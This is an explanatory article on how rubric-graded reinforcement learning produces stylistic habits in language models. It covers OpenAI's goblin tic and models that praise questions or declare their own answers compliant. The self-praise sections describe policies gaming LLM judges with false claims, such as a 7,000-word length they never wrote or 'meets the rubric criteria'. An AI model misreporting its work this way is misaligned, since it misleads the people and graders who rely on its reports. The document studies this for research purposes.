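# Stylistic habits that rubric-graded reinforcement learning leaves in model prose

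## How rubric grading works and how a habit can be traced to it

Rubric-graded reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks where no program can check whether an answer is right, such as medical advice, research reports and creative writing. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer. A second language model, the LLM judge, scores the answer against a rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for the quality the developers want. A policy can sometimes raise its score without writing any better, which is called reward hacking.

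Some reward hacking affects a model's style. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that developers of rubric-trained systems have reported overlong answers, self-praise and flattery of the reader. Such a habit is difficult to trace to the rubric, or to the judge that applies it, because the policy has usually gone through several other kinds of training before rubric training, and any of them may have caused it.

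### From imitation to rubrics

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through a set of steps called post-training.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or a stronger model. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model on many of these choices to give any new answer a single score, then train the fine-tuned model (the policy) to produce answers that score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on the pairs of chosen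 and rejected answers, without a reward model. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning followed by RLHF as close to universal in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*.

A reward model scores a reply with a single number, which doesn't show why the reply earned that score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models pick up on superficial features such as length, formatting quirks and the raters' biases. Mathematics and programming tasks can avoid this problem because a program can compare the final result with a known one or run the code against tests. A question about a child's fever has no answer key, and a reply may be accurate but omit the warning signs, or list them all but get the dose wrong.

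Rubrics are meant to fill this gap. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the use of written criteria in training to Constitutional AI (2022), which applied one fixed set of principles to every prompt, followed by Rule Based Rewards (2024), which turned short natural-language rules into rewards for safety. In July 2025, Gunjal's and Viswanathan's groups each published a method that writes a separate list of criteria for each prompt.

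Gunjal and colleagues worked with about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, read a reference answer to each prompt and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as judge. In one version, it checked each criterion separately and a formula added up the results. In another, it read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The single score worked better overall, with a relative gain of up to 31% on a medical benchmark over training on a judge's score without a rubric. It also leaves more room for the judge's own preferences, so a habit that develops under it could come from the judge as easily as from the rubric.

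Viswanathan and colleagues built checklists for 130,000 instructions that people had typed to chatbots. Four small models answered each instruction, and a larger model listed the ways those answers could fail. A judge then scored every item from 0 to 100, with the help of a program for items that could be checked exactly, and the policy was trained with DPO on the better and worse answers. In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response when the user had asked for the response itself. The team suspected reward hacking and added an item to every checklist, at the maximum weight, requiring a direct answer without excessive or off-topic information.

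HealthBench, the medical benchmark in Gunjal's results, recurs throughout this research. OpenAI released it in 2025. It contains 5,000 multi-turn clinical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*, an independent analysis. Each conversation has its own rubric. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* lists the areas the criteria cover as factual accuracy, completeness, clarity, context awareness, communication and instruction following.

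OpenAI built HealthBench as a test, but researchers also train on it. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 of its prompts and trained on 3,500 others, using either physicians' rubrics or model-written ones. On the held-out prompts, the policy trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. The policy trained with model-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the rubric-writing model had seen a reference answer and 32.0% when it had not. Such results give developers little reason to pay physicians for every rubric, so language models often write the criteria as well as apply them.

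### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the calculation in a general form. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should not. The judge decides, yes or no, whether each criterion holds. The reward is then:

(weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)

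The result always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine to take, and the rubric has four criteria whose absolute weights add up to 12. A short answer gives only the correct dose. A long answer gives the dose, lists three side effects, recommends seeing a doctor, and states something false.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer earns | Long answer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
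| States the dose | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lists three side effects | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Contains a false claim | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward | | 7/12 | 10/12 |

The long answer scores higher, so training moves the policy towards it. The false claim earns no points, and a long answer without it would score 12/12. But the side effects and the referral add five points and the error subtracts two, so the policy gains from the additions even if they bring an error every time. The short answer would score higher only if the false claim subtracted more than five points. The rubric has no items for length, tone or padding, so they don't lower the score.

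Presence criteria reward an answer for containing something, and absence criteria reward it for avoiding a fault. An absence criterion can have a negative weight, but Gunjal and colleagues phrase theirs positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), which lets them use an ordinary weighted average. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes HealthBench's scoring as dividing by the positive weights alone, which changes the scale in the dose example but not the order of the two answers. The balance between the two types of criteria matters more than the notation, and in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, presence criteria account for most of the total weight.

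Rubric designers know that models can game rubrics. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reproduces the instructions for its rubric-writing model, which include a rule that templates, keyword stuffing, excessive length or superficial coverage should not easily earn a high score. A rubric written to those instructions may still fail to prevent gaming, because the judge has to tell superficial coverage from substantive coverage.

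A reward does nothing until an algorithm turns it into a change in the policy. The usual choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Of the nineteen methods in Shan and Shao's main comparison, nine use GRPO or an extension of it. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt (Gunjal and colleagues took sixteen), the grader scores them all, and each answer receives an "advantage":

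(its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ (the group's standard deviation)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Suppose a group of four answers to the dose question has two long answers that score 10/12 and two short ones that score 7/12. The mean is 8.5/12 and the standard deviation is 1.5/12, so the long answers receive +1 and the short ones −1. If the long answers had scored only 8/12, they would still have received +1. When nothing else separates the answers, dividing by the standard deviation gives a small difference in score the same advantage as a large one, so a judge's slight preference can have quite a strong effect on training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that some researchers have proposed dropping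 the division because it introduces bias.

*RePO* (2025) points out that if every answer in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO also can't reinforce a phrase that never occurs in the policy's answers, however highly the judge would score it. And it gives every word in an answer the same value. When the long answer wins because it mentions side effects, its headings, opening compliment and false claim all become more likely too. A habit can therefore spread without earning any points itself, because it tends to appear in answers that do.

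### Three kinds of evidence

A preference test checks whether a grader scores text with a habit above otherwise similar text without it. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which Chinese readers regard as a mark of machine writing. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a human reference. The team made edited copies of answers that contained it, including one that reversed the order ("Y, not X") and one that kept only Y. Three of five reward models preferred the original order to the reversed one. Even among pairs that a separate model had rated equal in quality, they chose the original in 73% to 78% of untied comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5.5, as LLM judge, preferred the original to the Y-only copy in passages where nobody had suggested X, and its preference was no stronger where the correction served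 a purpose.

In such a test, deleting "not X" removes some content along with the mannerism, so the reversed copy is the cleaner comparison. Even a clean result describes only the grader and cannot show that any policy learned the habit from it. The laboratories behind commercial models seldom disclose which graders they used. Peng's five reward models also gave different results. One had only a weak preference for the original order, and one favoured the reversed version.

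A training trend is the measured rise or fall of a habit across checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during one training run. It can show which stage of training a habit grew in, and it works best with many checkpoints. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measures 741 checkpoints, from pretraining through fine-tuning and DPO to reinforcement learning, to find out when models start to side with whoever is pressing them. Peng and colleagues had twelve checkpoints from five families of openly released models. All five families used "not X, but Y" more after supervised fine-tuning, and the two with a DPO stage used it still more after that stage.

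Trends during training are suggestive, but answers also get longer, the subject matter shifts and the policy becomes more competent, and a habit may rise along with any of these. Peng and colleagues say that their checkpoints do not establish which stage or which data caused the increase. Ten of their twelve open checkpoints also used the construction less often than the human reference did, so the trend in those models falls short of explaining why it is so common in the commercial ones. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise call their analysis of rubric types correlational, and they did only one training run per configuration, so they could not measure how much results vary by chance between runs.

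A reward intervention tests whether changing the reward changes the habit. Wang and colleagues built an environment for this, CHERRL. An ordinary judge scores each answer against the rubric, a second judge checks for one chosen feature, and the reward is the ordinary score plus 0.5 if the feature is present. CHERRL records the ordinary score separately, so it shows when the reward keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. The four features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular output format. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each feature on two datasets, one of general instructions and one from HealthBench, and trained comparison models without the bonus. Six of the eight combinations produced the habit. The model did not learn to use blessing phrases on the general instructions or the special format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues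 suspect that these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to find during training, which would fit the way GRPO compares answers.

This is the strongest evidence of cause, but it has limits. Producing a habit by adding a reward proves that such a reward can cause the habit, but not that it did so in another company's model, where the bias may have been much weaker than a flat bonus of 0.5. Penalties need even more careful interpretation, because a penalty can remove a habit whatever caused it. If a developer deducts points for bulleted lists and the lists disappear, that doesn't show that reward produced them. Likewise, Viswanathan's extra checklist item is a sensible repair, but its success would be little evidence of why the overviews appeared. A more informative experiment removes the suspected reward, changes nothing else, and checks whether the habit still develops.

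### Other places a habit can come from

The earliest possible source of a habit is pretraining text. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait", which reasoning models write before they reconsider a step and which many people credit to reinforcement learning. In the openly documented model OLMo-3 7B, the word appeared only 0.04 times per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one) after the main phase of pretraining, but 4.03 times after mid-training, a later phase on selected data that included worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to 12.7. Measurements taken only before and after reinforcement learning would have shown a large increase but not where the word came from. When the base model lacked the word, reinforcement learning almost never produced it. In 17 of 18 such runs the rate stayed below 0.05 per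 thousand, although accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 points. These runs used mathematics problems, mostly with rewards for correct final answers, so the figures do not carry over to rubric grading, but rubric-graded training could also amplify a habit the model already had.

A model can also pick up a habit by imitating other models during supervised fine-tuning. Kou and colleagues found that 13 of 14 models with no "wait" in their base version adopted it after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, which suggests that the wording closely follows the training examples. Imitation is hard to separate from grading because LLM judges tend to favour their own text, a bias that Cameron R. Wolfe lists in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. A policy that has copied its judge's style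 may score well for that reason alone.

RLHF also passes on the tastes of human raters. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward found results consistent with human feedback being a source of overused words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), they had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before post-training and one from after, continue thousands of scientific abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the earlier version's output and 51.4 times in the later one's. To see whether raters could be responsible, they recruited 400 people, most of them in Africa, where technology companies often hire for this work, and showed them pairs of abstracts in which one had more of the overused words. After exclusions for inattention, participants preferred that abstract 52.4% of the time.

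That margin is small, though training can amplify it. The experiment measured only human preferences, and the two versions of Llama differ in their fine-tuning as well as in their exposure to preferences. Raters' tastes also change. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* reports that the participants tended not to prefer texts with "delve" or "nuanced", possibly because people now associate those words with ChatGPT. How much this matters for rubric training depends on the starting model. Mahmoud and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training and could already have favored certain words. Gunjal and colleagues began with the base version of the same model.

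A system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the user's message, can produce a habit without any training. It is often hidden from the user and may ask for headings, brevity or a warm tone. Researchers can test for its influence by querying the model directly rather than through a chat product. Peng and colleagues sent each question to the commercial models as a single user message and still found "not X, but Y" in the responses. This check is good but incomplete, because a provider can add instructions that the caller never sees.

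## OpenAI's goblins: a verbal tic traced to one reward

Outside researchers can measure a commercial model's habits but seldom see the rewards behind them. OpenAI could examine both when ChatGPT began filling its metaphors with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on April 29, traces the habit to a reward for one style of writing. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression only weakly tied to what the passage needs. By that definition, a "little goblin" in an explanation of a software bug, unlike a goblin in a fantasy story, may well be a tic if the model keeps mentioning such creatures.

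### From user complaints to one personality

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking for specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It gives no absolute rates, so both words may still have been rare.

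A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, which users noticed too. A second internal analysis found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in the chats of people who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in other responses.

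The personality had its own system prompt, which told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise", to undercut pretension with playful language and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Such a prompt encourages whimsy even without special training, so the clustering alone does not show that a reward was responsible. OpenAI argues that the clustering is evidence against a general internet fashion, which should have spread more evenly. But a model that had picked up goblins from the internet might still mention them mainly to users who had asked for playfulness. The word's apparent rise with successive releases was a better clue, and it made OpenAI suspect its training for personalities.

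### What the reward favoured

That training included a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to go through answers that models had written during reinforcement learning and compare those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward stood out from the other reward signals. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to answers with either word.

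This preference test has an advantage over most others because OpenAI ran it on a reward that had been used to train the models. But the two sets of answers differed in more than one word. Answers that mentioned goblins probably also had more jokes and livelier comparisons, so the reward may have favoured playfulness in general. Peng and colleagues' edited copies avoid much of this problem because they changed only the construction under study. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, not answers, and OpenAI does not report how large the scoring advantage was.

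The tic may spread in much the same way whether the reward favoured goblins or the playful answers that contained them, since a method such as GRPO reinforces both alike. The difference matters more for fixing the tic, because if the reward favoured playfulness in general, a developer who banned goblins but kept the reward might soon see a different tic.

OpenAI does not say what type of grader produced the Nerdy reward. An LLM judge could have scored answers against a rubric, or a reward model could have learned the tastes of human raters. Before OpenAI published its explanation, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of raters "must have been really into it", in a comment reproduced in the forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. OpenAI's account confirms that a reward was involved but does not say whether raters were. The case is therefore evidence about rewards for style,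 but it does not show that a rubric was at fault. A rubric item that rewards playful language could fail in the same way, and Wang and colleagues have deliberately produced word habits by adding a bonus for chosen words to a rubric score.

### How the tic spread

A third of the goblin mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with it. To find out whether the habit was spreading beyond the Nerdy personality, OpenAI tracked how often creature words appeared during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

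Nerdy's share of "goblin" mentions can stay the same while the word becomes more common everywhere. Suppose the word starts at 39 mentions per thousand Nerdy responses and 0.5 per thousand others, which matches the 78-fold gap. If both rates double, to 78 and 1, Nerdy still accounts for two thirds of all mentions, but other users see the word twice as often.

The tic's spread beyond Nerdy responses is unsurprising because the model uses the same weights with and without the Nerdy prompt. An update that makes goblins more likely after the prompt can also make them more likely without it, and a reward applied only to Nerdy responses does not discourage them elsewhere. Because the tic also appeared where it was not rewarded, it looks more like a habit than a strategy for raising the score.

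The two curves run parallel over training, but anything else in the same training that encouraged whimsy could have raised both rates. The audit makes this less likely, since the Nerdy reward stood out from the other signals. Training a copy of the model without that reward and counting how often it mentions goblins would be a cleaner test, but OpenAI reports no such run.

OpenAI also describes a second route, through supervised fine-tuning. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for further training, which creates a feedback loop:

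1. The reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of those answers happen to contain a goblin, and training makes the goblin more likely along with the rest of the answer.
3. The answers that the model writes during later training, known as rollouts, contain more goblins.
4. Developers put some of the rollouts into the data for supervised fine-tuning.
5. A model that imitates those examples produces goblins more readily, so its own rollouts contain more of them.

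The fourth step can let the habit persist without the reward that started it, because a model can learn to mention goblins by copying example answers. Those examples can also be used to train a later model. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

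Such data is easy to make. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how fine-tuned habits carry over between contexts, includes one such dataset. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt and an order to include a goblin in every answer. They then ran 10,000 ordinary user messages through it and kept only the answers that complied. When asked for the time in Perth, the model offered "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". OpenAI gave no such order. By its account, a reward that favoured answers mentioning creatures selected for them without anyone noticing.

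GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained examples of the tic, but OpenAI's report does not show how much they contributed to it. OpenAI does not say what share of the data contained creature words or compare the model with one trained on the same data without them.

### Goblins before GPT-5.1

Some users saw "goblin" and "gremlin" in ChatGPT's replies long before November 2025. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) traces both words through the blogger's own chat history. The first "gremlin" came from GPT-4o on November 23, 2024, and the word became frequent in March and April 2025. The first "goblin" appeared on March 27, 2025, in a conversation that no longer loads but was probably also with GPT-4o. GPT-5 used "gremlin" in August.

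The blogger Ace Linguist suspects that the goblins came from social media. Tumblr users have long called themselves gremlins and goblins (as in "art goblin"), and the usage has spread to Reddit. In 2024, OpenAI made a deal to train on Reddit's content and reportedly made a similar one for Tumblr's. The blogger admits that the link is speculative, since nobody outside OpenAI knows which models trained on that text. The blogger also suggests that a casual tone makes the creatures more likely to appear, having used only an authoritative voice with Codex and never seen it mention a goblin.

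One person's chat history cannot show how common a word was across ChatGPT, but there is little reason to doubt these sightings. OpenAI says the pattern may have started earlier and links to a Reddit thread about what ChatGPT calls people. The 175% increase also suggests earlier use, because a percentage increase requires a starting level above zero.

The early sightings make it harder to argue that the tic came only from the Nerdy reward. OpenAI does not say when it introduced that reward, but its account does not connect the reward with GPT-4o. The word probably came from earlier training before any reward amplified it, as with "wait" in Kou and colleagues' measurements, and informal writing on the internet is a plausible source. Social media could explain why ChatGPT could produce the joke, and even why it did so mostly for users who wanted playfulness, but not why a reward scored answers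 that mentioned creatures higher or why those answers kept becoming more frequent during training.

### The remedies and what followed

Creature words in GPT-5.4 Thinking became less common after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Retiring a personality removes a system prompt but presumably doesn't change the trained model, so the drop mainly shows how much the prompt had contributed and provides little evidence about the reward.

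For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality but used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 had, so the Nerdy prompt cannot explain the increase. Inherited fine-tuning examples could be the cause, but the reward may also have been active for part of GPT-5.5's training, and OpenAI's account does not separate the two effects.

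Employees noticed the problem as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin. OpenAI responded with a line in the instructions that Codex gives the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the line on his blog the day before OpenAI's explanation appeared. It begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and extends the ban to all other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. In the text that Gizmodo reproduced, a similar ban just before it covers another tic, the platitude in which a model promises to do something good rather than something obviously bad.

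An instruction like this suppresses the habit without removing it. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the line, for users who wanted the creature words back. Arena, a site where people compare models, had no such instruction. It posted a chart of creature words in successive GPT models and said that it confirmed the phenomenon. Gizmodo describes chat logs in which a Google employee's GPT-5.5 agent used "goblin" in several messages in one day.

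The tic was still easy to miss. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* put short questions to five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, ten times each. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times, while GPT-5.5 never did and favoured "garden". An open question about fantasy and adventure produced two goblins in fifty answers. The post took these results as evidence against a cause in human feedback, then conceded the point after OpenAI published its explanation. Its questions were poorly suited to detecting the habit, since a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor. A tic that depends on tone and length should be tested in the kind of conversation where people noticed it.

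Complaints about the tic seem to have faded with later models, but it is uncertain whether the models dropped it or users tired of the joke. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, a collection of reactions to GPT-5.6 from July 2026, contains mostly praise for the model's writing. Its only allusion to goblins is an OpenAI employee's joke that people were not paying enough attention to "goblinbench". Wu and colleagues reviewed public discussion up to October 1, 2026, and the complaints they report about GPT-6 Astra concern dense wording and repeated explanations. They also warn that comparable measurements of the newest models are sparse.

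If a count showed that the creature words had disappeared, it would suggest that the repair had worked, but it would not isolate the effect of removing the reward. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at about the same time, and a filter against creature words could make them rarer whatever their cause.

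## Self-praise and claims of having followed the instructions

Some developers have noticed during training that their models had begun to open answers by complimenting the question, or to close them by claiming that the answer was excellent and met every requirement. These sentences don't help the reader, but they can raise the score if an LLM judge takes them at face value.

### What developers saw and did about it

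*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the habit in a Meta project that trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. An LLM judge checked each answer against a rubric, and the answer received a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 if it missed any. In early runs, the model started adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" When only one criterion is in doubt, a remark that sways the judge on it can raise the reward from 0 to 1.

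The team trained the judge on criterion-by-criterion verdicts from human annotators, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. The team also added two criteria to every rubric. The answer must be free of "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and its last sentence must be complete.

A request for kindergarten jokes shows why the last sentence needed checking. The user wanted up to five jokes about numbers, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. A policy trained without the two criteria followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, then added a paragraph vouching for the whole set. It then revised one joke, repeated the full answer, and had started repeating it again when the text broke off. A policy trained with the criteria wrote five jokes and nothing else.

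The first policy also wrongly claimed that about half of its jokes were about fruit or vegetables, when four out of five were. But the clean answer did no better on that instruction, since all five of its jokes were about fruit or vegetables. In another example, the prompt asked for a party invitation with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the original judge counted its exclamation marks and rewrote the invitation over and over, while the policy trained with the improved judge wrote it once but used ten exclamation marks.

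In these examples, the repairs removed the announcements, but the answers did not follow the instructions any better. The full training recipe, however, raised the share of test answers that met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%. He and colleagues say that the added criteria fully addressed self-evaluation, but they support this with selected examples and do not count how often the remarks appeared before and after the criteria were added.

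Huang, Zhuang and colleagues at Ant Group and Zhejiang University trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics (*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, 2025). This model also quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The team sorted answers with suspiciously high rewards into recurring patterns, then wrote a separate rubric to catch opening praise for the user's question and praise for the answer itself.

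The prompt for this check tells a language model to isolate the answer's first sentence and decide whether it praises the question. "This is a great question" counts, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not, because it praises the subject. The model then searches the text for favourable remarks about the answer itself, such as a note that calls it well structured and comprehensive. An answer with either feature scores zero regardless of its other merits, which makes the check much stronger than an ordinary negative criterion, which a policy can offset by earning points elsewhere.

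Huang and colleagues report that the veto made training more stable. Before they added it, sudden jumps in reward had made further training pointless. Afterwards, they could train for longer. They don't report how often either habit occurred. As worded, the check would also miss some cases, such as a compliment in the second sentence.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the model Kimi K2, used similar rules in 2025. Kimi K2 judged pairs of its own answers against several rubrics, including two rules meant to prevent reward hacking. One barred answers from opening with a compliment to the user or the question. The other targeted any sentence or clause explaining why the answer was good or how it had fulfilled the request. Moonshot warned that these rules also discouraged disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", so the model might sometimes sound more certain than it should.

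Three developers with different models and judges wrote rules against self-evaluation, and two of them also banned opening compliments, so these habits are unlikely to be quirks of one training run. The rules are weaker evidence of where the habits came from, because Llama 4 Maverick and the Qwen model had already been through post-training and may have learned to compliment questions from human raters before any training with rubrics.

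### Why a judge credits the claim

A judge decides whether an answer meets a criterion by reading the answer, including any claims it contains about itself. Suppose a criterion requires at least 7,000 words. Language models are poor at counting words, but a sentence stating that the answer is at least 7,000 words long matches the criterion almost exactly. Writing that sentence is much easier for a policy than writing 7,000 words, and a general claim to have met every requirement may help with several criteria at once.

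Opening compliments may arise differently. One of Huang and colleagues' rubrics for creative and empathetic tasks grades whether the answer makes a genuine connection with the user, and a judge could easily mistake flattery for such a connection.

How much a bare claim can earn is clearest in an experiment by a separate group at Meta and New York University. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained Qwen models on science questions using two recipes. Both ended with reinforcement learning on a rubric score but began differently:

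- **Fine-tuning first.** The policy imitated finished answers by a larger model that had seen the rubric.
- **Distillation first.** The policy wrote its own answers, and the larger model, again with the rubric in view, supplied its preferences for the next token at every point.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for references to the rubric and for self-descriptions flagged 75.2% of answers from the fine-tuning recipe and 1.7% from the distillation recipe. The team then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers without giving credit for bare claims of correctness or compliance. The average score across all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404 for the fine-tuning recipe and from 0.894 to 0.889 for the distillation recipe. If the unflagged answers kept their scores, the flagged answers from the fine-tuning recipe lost about 0.57 on average.

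The same judge model was used both times, so changing its instructions was enough to change how it treated the claims. Some of the drop could come from the judge becoming stricter in general. The distillation recipe is a weak check on this because the team regraded so few of its answers.

One published answer shows how wrong the original grading could be. The task was to derive a physics formula for particles that must keep a minimum distance from one another. An excerpt from the fine-tuned policy's answer describes the steps of a derivation, mentions a length of at least 7,000 words and ends with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave that answer a perfect 1.000, but gave 0.648 to an answer from the distillation recipe that set out the formula and its constraint.

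The policy never had access to a rubric, so its references to one probably came from the fine-tuning examples, whose teacher did have access. The flagged phrases then became more common during reinforcement learning, much as "wait" did in reasoning models. But the teacher's access to the rubric cannot fully explain the references, because the distillation recipe also used a teacher with that access.

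### Planting a preference for self-praise

Developers usually have to infer a judge's preferences from the answers it rewards. CHERRL, a test environment built by Wang and colleagues, plants a known preference. It adds 0.5 to the ordinary score, which runs from 0 to 1, when a second judge finds one chosen feature, so the feature is worth half as much as a perfect answer. The model being trained was Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3.5-27B acted as both judges. Three of the four features tested were particular words, blessing phrases (polite or reassuring sign-offs), and a rigid three-part format. The rewarded words were "empower" and its relatives on the dataset of general instructions, and closing phrases such as "feel free" on HealthBench.

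Wang and colleagues combine two measurements to determine when the hacking starts. The first is the reward gap, the average difference between the full reward and the ordinary score at a given training step. The two differ only by the bonus, so the gap equals half the share of answers in which the second judge detects the feature. A gap of 0.10 means that the judge detects it in a fifth of the answers.

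The second measurement, shortcut prevalence, is the share of answers with full reward (at least 0.99) that contain the feature, as detected by text-matching rules. The onset is the first step at which both measurements, averaged over five neighbouring steps, reach their thresholds. The team tried twelve combinations of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and from 15% to 30% for prevalence. It took the most common result as the onset and gave the earliest and latest results as a range.

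| Rewarded feature | Onset on general instructions (range) | Onset on HealthBench (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | step 116 (115–161) | step 91 (91–95) |
| Blessing phrases | no hacking | step 68 (68–79) |
| Self-praise | step 478 (478–492) | step 460 (460–466) |
| Three-part format | step 301 (301–443) | no hacking |

Self-praise took the longest to develop on both datasets. The three-part format has a wide range because it rose gradually, so any single starting date is somewhat arbitrary. Five members of the team labelled the feature as absent, emerging or dominant in 120 answers from four of the runs, without knowing which stage of training each answer came from. All five agreed on 85 of the answers, so readers can recognise these features fairly consistently.

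Neither measurement tests whether the answers have become worse. An answer with the feature needs an ordinary score of only 0.49 to enter the high-scoring group, whereas an answer without it needs 0.99, so the group tends to fill with answers that have the feature. The onset is best understood as when the feature has spread. Evidence of harm comes from the ordinary score, which levelled off or fell after the onset while the full reward kept rising.

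The ordinary judge is also a language model and may have biases. To check it, two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps by hand. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095.

### What the self-praise cost

Wang and colleagues also tested the trained models on benchmarks. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Training on HealthBench raised this to 47.4 with the ordinary reward but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus. Bonuses for the other features did less damage, with final scores of 44.4 for the rewarded words and 43.2 for the blessing phrases.

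The models trained on general instructions followed a similar pattern on IFBench, a test of instruction following. The original model scored 31.7, the model with ordinary training scored 33.3, and the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7. The models trained with the rewarded words and with the three-part format each scored 27.3.

Few judges are likely to give a boast half the score of a perfect answer, though. A smaller bonus might do less harm, because the policy would have more reward left to gain from improving its content.

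A developer who relied on a different benchmark could also have missed the damage. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers in pairs, the self-praising model trained on general instructions scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the model trained without the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge favored the habits. But the self-praising model trained on HealthBench scored 8.5 on Arena-Hard, against 10.6 for its counterpart, so the judge did not favor the habits consistently.

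### Why the policy found some features sooner

Wang and colleagues propose that a policy discovers a rewarded feature sooner if the feature already tends to occur in good answers. To measure this, they took the first 60 training steps, before any hacking had begun, and counted an answer as successful if its ordinary score was above 0.5. They then calculated an odds ratio:

(odds of the feature among successful answers) ÷ (odds of the feature among unsuccessful answers)

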